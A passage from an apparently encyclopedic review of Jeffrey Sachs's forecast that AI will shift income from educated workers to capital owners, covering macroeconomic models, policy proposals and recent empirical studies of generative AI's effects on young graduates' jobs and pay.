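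Coding initially pays better because coders can also sell the right to use their code in the future. But old code does the same work as new code, so as it accumulates, firms need fewer coders. Coders move into services, which lowers pay there. People also put savings into old code instead of physical capital. In the main simulation, wages first rise by 7.6 percent, then eventually fall to 24.8 percent below their starting level. Physical capital falls by 65 percent. Welfare rises by 14.2 percent for the first young generation and falls by 16.5 percent for people born in the long run.

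People save only 20 percent of their income in that simulation. If they save 85 percent, later generations gain, even though wages end slightly lower. In another version, services need both kinds of workers and people save 70 percent. High-tech wages end 18.1 percent lower and low-tech wages 10.8 percent higher, but higher returns on savings leave both groups better off. This version is closer to Sachs's forecast that AI will shift income away from educated workers than the chapter's simulations are, because what high-tech workers produce replaces them.

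Benzell and colleagues simulate code that many firms can use at once and find that making it free can leave workers worse off. If coders can charge every firm for their code, long-run welfare rises by 11.5 percent. If all code becomes public after one period, coders earn nothing from its later use, and it still competes with the new code they write. High-tech workers then lose 9.7 percent and low-tech workers gain 8.0 percent, though other parameter values would leave both groups worse off. But the case for strong intellectual property rights depends on new firms being able to enter the market freely. If a few firms dominated the market, private code could also lower wages as it accumulated.

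### Who saves, and who inherits

The results in all three papers depend on the assumption that people save for their own old age and leave no bequests. Benzell and colleagues acknowledge that the harm could not arise with a single, infinitely lived saver. A shortage of capital would raise interest rates, and such a saver would then save more. The same reasoning rules out long-run harm in the chapter's own model.

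Ghazanchyan and colleagues consider two assumptions crucial to Sachs and Kotlikoff's result: that machines replace unskilled workers very easily throughout the economy, and that the old pass nothing on. They point out that about half of households plan to leave an estate. When they add parents who care enough about their children's welfare to pass the windfall down, every generation can gain.

Benzell and colleagues had already considered such links between generations and called the evidence against them "very strong", though Kotlikoff co-wrote the studies they cite. The argument also requires parents to give their children more because machines have cut the children's wages, which is different from planning to leave them a house. And families without wealth have nothing to pass on, as the IMF economists themselves recognize.

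The IMF paper also shows, apparently by accident, that the harm to later generations depends heavily on the parameters. It states as a general proposition that better machines harm all later generations, but people born from period 4 onward are better off than before in its own example, where the exponent on basic work is 0.74 and machine productivity rises by 35 percent. The saving-rate test explains this result, because 0.26/0.74 is 0.35, which is below the saving rate of 0.5.

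Ghazanchyan and colleagues then add AI that does skilled work to their model, and conclude that it benefits all generations. This holds when AI improves by 16 percent and machines for unskilled work improve by 6 percent, but young people's income falls when both improve by 16 percent. The model also assumes that the young do no skilled work, so AI cannot compete with them directly.

Another objection is to the assumption in Sachs's models that young wage earners do all the saving. Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, point out that most American wage earners live from paycheck to paycheck. In their own model, workers save nothing and long-lived capitalists do all the investing. Wages fall at first under the same condition as in Sachs and Kotlikoff, with ordinary capital in place of skills. But higher profits lead capitalists to invest more, both in robots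 and in the buildings and equipment that workers use, so wages eventually recover and pass their old level.

Wages can take most of a working life to recover. In one of the more optimistic scenarios, robot productivity triples and wages stay below their starting level for 20 years before ending up 24 percent higher. Over the whole path, workers' welfare falls by about 1 percent and capitalists' rises by 24 percent. In other scenarios, wages stay low for 20 to more than 50 years. When robots replace only low-skilled workers, those workers' wages fall by 26 to 56 percent in the long run. If robots are perfect substitutes for labor, as they are for unskilled labor in the Sachs and Kotlikoff example, wages never recover. Berg and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that wages must stay low for everyone, but much less reason to expect low-skilled workers' wages to recover.

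Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning (2019) make a more general case for optimism in *Robot Arithmetic*. They show that new technology raises average wages if markets are competitive, the interest rate returns to its old level, and investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Workers as a group must then receive the gains, because capital earns no more than before and firms make no excess profit, though some workers can still lose. In the Sachs and Kotlikoff example, by contrast, the amount savers get back for each unit saved rises permanently from 5.1 to 20.3, and the old receive the gains.

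Interest rates are therefore a useful test of Sachs's models, and so far the evidence counts against them. Benzell and colleagues concede that real interest rates had fallen steadily since the mid-1980s, although their model implies that they should have risen. They suggest that some other scarce input could explain this, but their model does not include one. Capital per worker had grown by an average of 2.5 percent a year since 1985, but it had been shrinking since 2011.

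### Taxes, patents and public ownership

The models show that some transfer can make every generation better off, but the best transfer depends on details the models leave out. The transfer in *Robots Are Us* would tax the high-skilled workers who gain from the initial boom and invest the proceeds, while the transfers in the other two papers tax the old.

Sachs's chapter proposes no such policy, but the next chapter in the same volume, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz 2019), analyzes remedies. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that if machines can do all human work, growth will eventually depend on something nobody can produce more of, such as land, and its owners would receive the gains. The government could tax those gains without reducing the supply of that resource, and so compensate workers without lowering production.

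They also disagree with *Robots Are Us* about intellectual property. In their model, longer patents hurt workers by keeping prices high and encouraging the invention of machines that replace labor. A tax on capital could pay to compensate workers if it did not reduce the supply of capital much. The two papers differ mainly because the workers in *Robots Are Us* are also the inventors. Most employees own no patents or software, so Korinek and Stiglitz's assumption is closer to reality for them.

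Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, consider what the US government could do. In their most disruptive scenario, GDP is 35 percent higher after thirty years, employment is 6 percent lower, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. They estimate that current law would tax that income at only about 15 percent. They expect higher rates to reduce saving and investment and to drive some capital abroad, effects that the simulation with the 70 percent tax leaves out.

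A public investment fund would resemble the stake in machines that Sachs and Kotlikoff describe, except that the government could buy shares with borrowed money or new taxes instead of seizing them. Dynan and colleagues think public ownership would be harder to reverse than a tax and harder for companies to avoid. But politicians might interfere with the fund's investments, and borrowing to buy shares exposes taxpayers to losses. The government could also put shares into individual accounts, which would give people more control and more chances to make mistakes. A universal basic income of $15,000 a year would cost over $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defense and interest.

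Because nobody knows which scenario will occur, they suggest that the government could start by buying small amounts of stock, or pass a law that triggers purchases if capital's share of income rises above a set level. Such a law would need a reliable measure of that share, and economists disagree about how to measure it.

In a *Boston Globe* article, *Smart machines and the future of jobs*, Sachs (2016) calls for taxing rich older shareholders to support poorer young workers. His options include lower payroll taxes, free college tuition, larger tax credits for low-wage workers, and a "reverse" Social Security system that pays the young. He also mentions a grant of capital to every newborn, paid for by a wealth tax, which is the closest of these to the fund in his model with Kotlikoff. The models generally support transfers in this direction, but they do not compare the options.

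The article also welcomes shorter working hours, although *Robots Are Us* finds that restricting the supply of labor reduces workers' total income and therefore saving and investment. MIT IDE's *Redefining Work, Income in the AI Economy* (2017), a report on a talk Sachs gave at MIT that March, describes him as more concerned with distributing income than with creating jobs. He suggested Norway and Sweden as possible models and favored combining taxes with transfers of wealth, but was unsure which method would work best.

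## Studies of workers and firms using generative AI

In January 2026 Sachs revisited his forecast using evidence from the first three years of generative AI. His report for the FII Institute, *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce*, argues that capital-biased technical change is replacing the skill-biased technical change that favored graduates from the late 1970s to about 2010. AI can do many of the tasks that firms used to give new graduates, and Sachs expects the owners of capital to receive most of the gain.

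The FII Institute is the Saudi foundation behind the Future Investment Initiative, an annual conference in Riyadh. Its American publicists, Prosek Partners (2026), filed their press pitches for the report under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law that requires disclosure of publicity work for foreign clients. The filing has no bearing on whether Sachs is right, but the pitches make stronger claims than his text. Prosek told journalists that productivity had risen "without any reflection in real wage earning". Sachs's abstract makes a similar claim, but he admits in the body of the report that the main productivity studies "say little about wages".

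Most of Sachs's evidence on capital is older than ChatGPT. He takes the decline in the labor share from papers published in 2014 and 2015, and the rise in corporate profits partly from a 2021 review. His newer evidence is that seven technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500's value in 2024–25. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect companies to earn worldwide, and Nvidia's profits come largely from selling AI chips to other companies, which may not have cut their wage bills to pay for them.

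### Experiments, Danish records and freelance work

The evidence on workers comes mainly from four studies with different designs.

| Design | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual rollout of an AI assistant in customer support | Issues resolved per hour | Up 14 to 15 percent, and over 30 percent for the least experienced |
| Randomized trial of ChatGPT for professional writing | Time and quality | About 40 percent faster, with quality rated 18 percent higher |
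| Danish survey of AI use linked to administrative records | Employment, hours and earnings | No significant effect by late 2024 |
| Comparison of freelancers in more and less exposed work | Monthly contracts and earnings | Writers: down 2 and 5 percent. Image work: down 3.7 and 9.4 percent |

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company whose more than 5,000 support agents got an AI assistant at different times, which let the economists compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. According to *What is really happening to jobs*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, highly skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their responses fell slightly. Noy and Zhang assigned ChatGPT at random in their writing trial, which makes its effect on speed and quality especially clear.

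Sachs writes that in both cases the immediate benefits go largely to the firm. In the writing trial, however, the researchers set the tasks, so no employer stood to gain. The support company probably did gain, but how much depends on things the study did not measure. Suppose that a support company pays out 60 percent of its income in wages and that its agents become 15 percent more productive. Ignoring the cost of the AI, there are at least three possibilities:

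- The company handles 15 percent more issues at the old price and pays its agents the same. The labor share falls to 60/1.15, or about 52 percent.
- Competition forces the price down by 13 percent. The company's income returns to its old level, the labor share stays at 60 percent, and customers receive the gain.
- Customers have no more issues to resolve. The company keeps 87 of every 100 agents, and the labor share again falls to about 52 percent.

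The productivity figure is the same in all three. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) likewise notes that task-level studies do not identify how workers, firms and consumers divide the gains.

Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study does measure pay. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to administrative records. Chatbots had changed these workers' tasks but had no significant effect on their earnings. This is evidence against a rapid loss of income for skilled workers, but it also suggests that they received little of the value of any time they saved. Earnings records cannot show whether their employers made more profit. Sachs could reasonably expect a different result in the United States, because Denmark has strong unions and he argues that weak ones will let American firms keep the gains.

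Freelancers are a better test of how AI affects pay, because they negotiate a new price for each job. Hui and colleagues found that earnings fell more than the number of contracts, which implies about 3 percent less income per contract for writers and 6 percent less for image work. Either rates fell or the jobs got smaller. But Sachs's chapter counts self-employed earnings as operating surplus, so its labor share would not change even if clients kept every dollar they saved on freelancers.

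### Young workers in exposed jobs

Sachs also points to new graduates' trouble finding work, though he allows that interest rates and adjustment after the pandemic contributed. The best-known evidence linking this trouble to AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly records of 3.5 to 5 million workers from ADP, the largest US payroll processor, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of their work language models could affect. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. This estimate controls for changes that affect a whole firm, such as a general hiring freeze. Older workers had no comparable decline.

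The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to help them do those tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and young workers have mostly textbook knowledge.

Their August 2026 revision puts the shortfall at 19 percent, using a simpler measure without the controls for each firm. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of young workers fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 percent in the other three, so it fell by about 19 percent in the exposed groups relative to the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). On the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Firms mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

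The main dispute is over timing. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. The risk in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and then leveled off. New graduates often cannot claim unemployment insurance, so the team also analyzed over 10 million LinkedIn profiles. Even before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. Iscenko and Curto Millet also reject AI as the explanation in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026). The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, which fits the timing better.

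Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, conceded part of this. With their strictest controls, the decline becomes significant only in 2024, and they think other causes explain at least some of the earlier fall. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that starts in 2024, since models were much better by then and more firms used them. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. So AI probably did not start the decline, but it may well have prolonged it.

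*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, gives other reasons for caution. The employment gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. After they improved their data, the estimates with controls for each firm also became more sensitive to the details of the method.

In the 2025 version, AI exposure made relatively little difference to young workers' employment in occupations where more than 70 percent of workers had degrees. Where fewer than 30 percent had degrees, there was a clear employment gap between more and less exposed occupations, and it extended to workers up to age 40. Many of the workers losing ground may therefore not be the educated ones in Sachs's forecast.

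Unemployment data offer him little support either. The rate for recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in the summer of 2026, when a new class entered the job market, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result held when they added graduates who wanted a job but were not searching for one. The Economic Policy Institute, whose figures on productivity and pay Sachs cites, also concludes in *Class of 2026* that AI exposure does not appear to be driving the weak job market for recent graduates.

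### What graduates earn

Pay is a closer measure of what Sachs forecasts than unemployment, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is employed but earns less. He concedes that there is "not yet any overall collapse in employment or wages" among college-educated workers, who still earn about 80 percent more than high-school graduates. That premium has been roughly flat since the early 2000s, which supports his view that the skill-biased era is over, but the flattening began too early to be an effect of generative AI.

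The strongest evidence for Sachs's view came out after his report. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) rated each college major's exposure to AI based on the jobs its recent graduates used to take. They tracked graduates' employment and earnings before and after late 2022. The Census Bureau's September 2026 version of the paper reports that for graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

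This seems to conflict with the payroll data, in which pay trends hardly differ between more and less exposed occupations, but the two studies follow different people. The payroll study compares full-time workers by current occupation, so its figures for programmers leave out the graduate working in a shop, whom the Census study still counts because it groups people by major. The payroll figures also cover only base pay, not bonuses or shares.

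Frank and colleagues have a more hopeful but weak result. They report that graduates whose courses taught AI-exposed skills had higher first-job pay after ChatGPT's release, but one standard deviation more of such coursework was associated with only 0.003 standard deviations more pay. In the same data, first jobs in exposed occupations paid relatively less after the release than before. All these salaries are estimates by the data firm Revelio Labs, based on details such as job title, employer and location.

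Even a lasting pay cut for new graduates would not show that owners of capital had gained, because the money could go to older colleagues. Fortune (2026) reports that J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, found that AI was reducing entry-level hiring while raising the wages of experienced workers in the same occupations. Technical change of this kind favors experience and redistributes income within labor's share. If Sachs counted experience as human capital, as he does training, this would be a rising return on human capital, whereas he predicts a shift away from skilled workers.

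Peter McCrory, the chief economist of Anthropic, sees a similar pattern in his company's usage data. According to Zhao Ying (2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, McCrory finds that skilled people are becoming more productive rather than being replaced wholesale. He expects inequality among workers to grow because highly paid workers are the main adopters. The experiments suggested it would shrink, but they gave novices the same tool as everyone else, while in ordinary workplaces skilled workers use it more. McCrory also expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labor. A temporary gain for skilled workers would not refute Sachs, because their pay also rises before it falls in his second simulation.

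### From jobs to the division of income

Sachs's forecast requires AI to move income from educated workers to the owners of capital, and entry-level hiring is too small a part of the economy to establish that. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the payroll sample in November 2022. About two-thirds of all jobs in the sample were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. If the same was true of young workers, the 19 percent shortfall comes to roughly 1 percent of all jobs, and a smaller share of pay because young workers earn less. Even if employers kept all of this pay as profit, a labor share of 60 percent would fall by only about half a percentage point.

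Studies of firms address the question more directly but do not settle it. SIEPR describes a study in which employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after firms adopted AI, but that may only mean that growing firms buy more AI. In a Census survey, 5 percent of firms reported any effect on employment, and increases were as common as decreases. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites research by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found a stock market premium for firms more exposed to generative AI. Investors evidently expected these firms' owners to gain, but the gain could come at the expense of competing firms rather than workers.

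A better test would compare wages, prices and profits at the same firms before and after they adopt AI. It would also include the firms' payments to AI suppliers, since some of the profit may go to those suppliers. It would still not measure effects on all firms at once, such as the crowding out of other investment that Krugman describes.

Sachs's forecast could also come true without any fall in workers' total pay. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. The labor share falls from 60 to about 45 percent, but GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI. Total labor income is therefore almost the same as without AI, because 0.45 × 1.32 is about 0.60, as Tabarrok (2026) emphasizes in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*. Nearly one in five cognitive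 workers is unemployed in this scenario, so many educated people lose badly even though total labor income barely changes. Beyond a falling labor share, Sachs also writes that wages could stagnate or even decline for the median graduate. The earnings of recent graduates in exposed majors are an early sign of that, but they cover only the start of a career.
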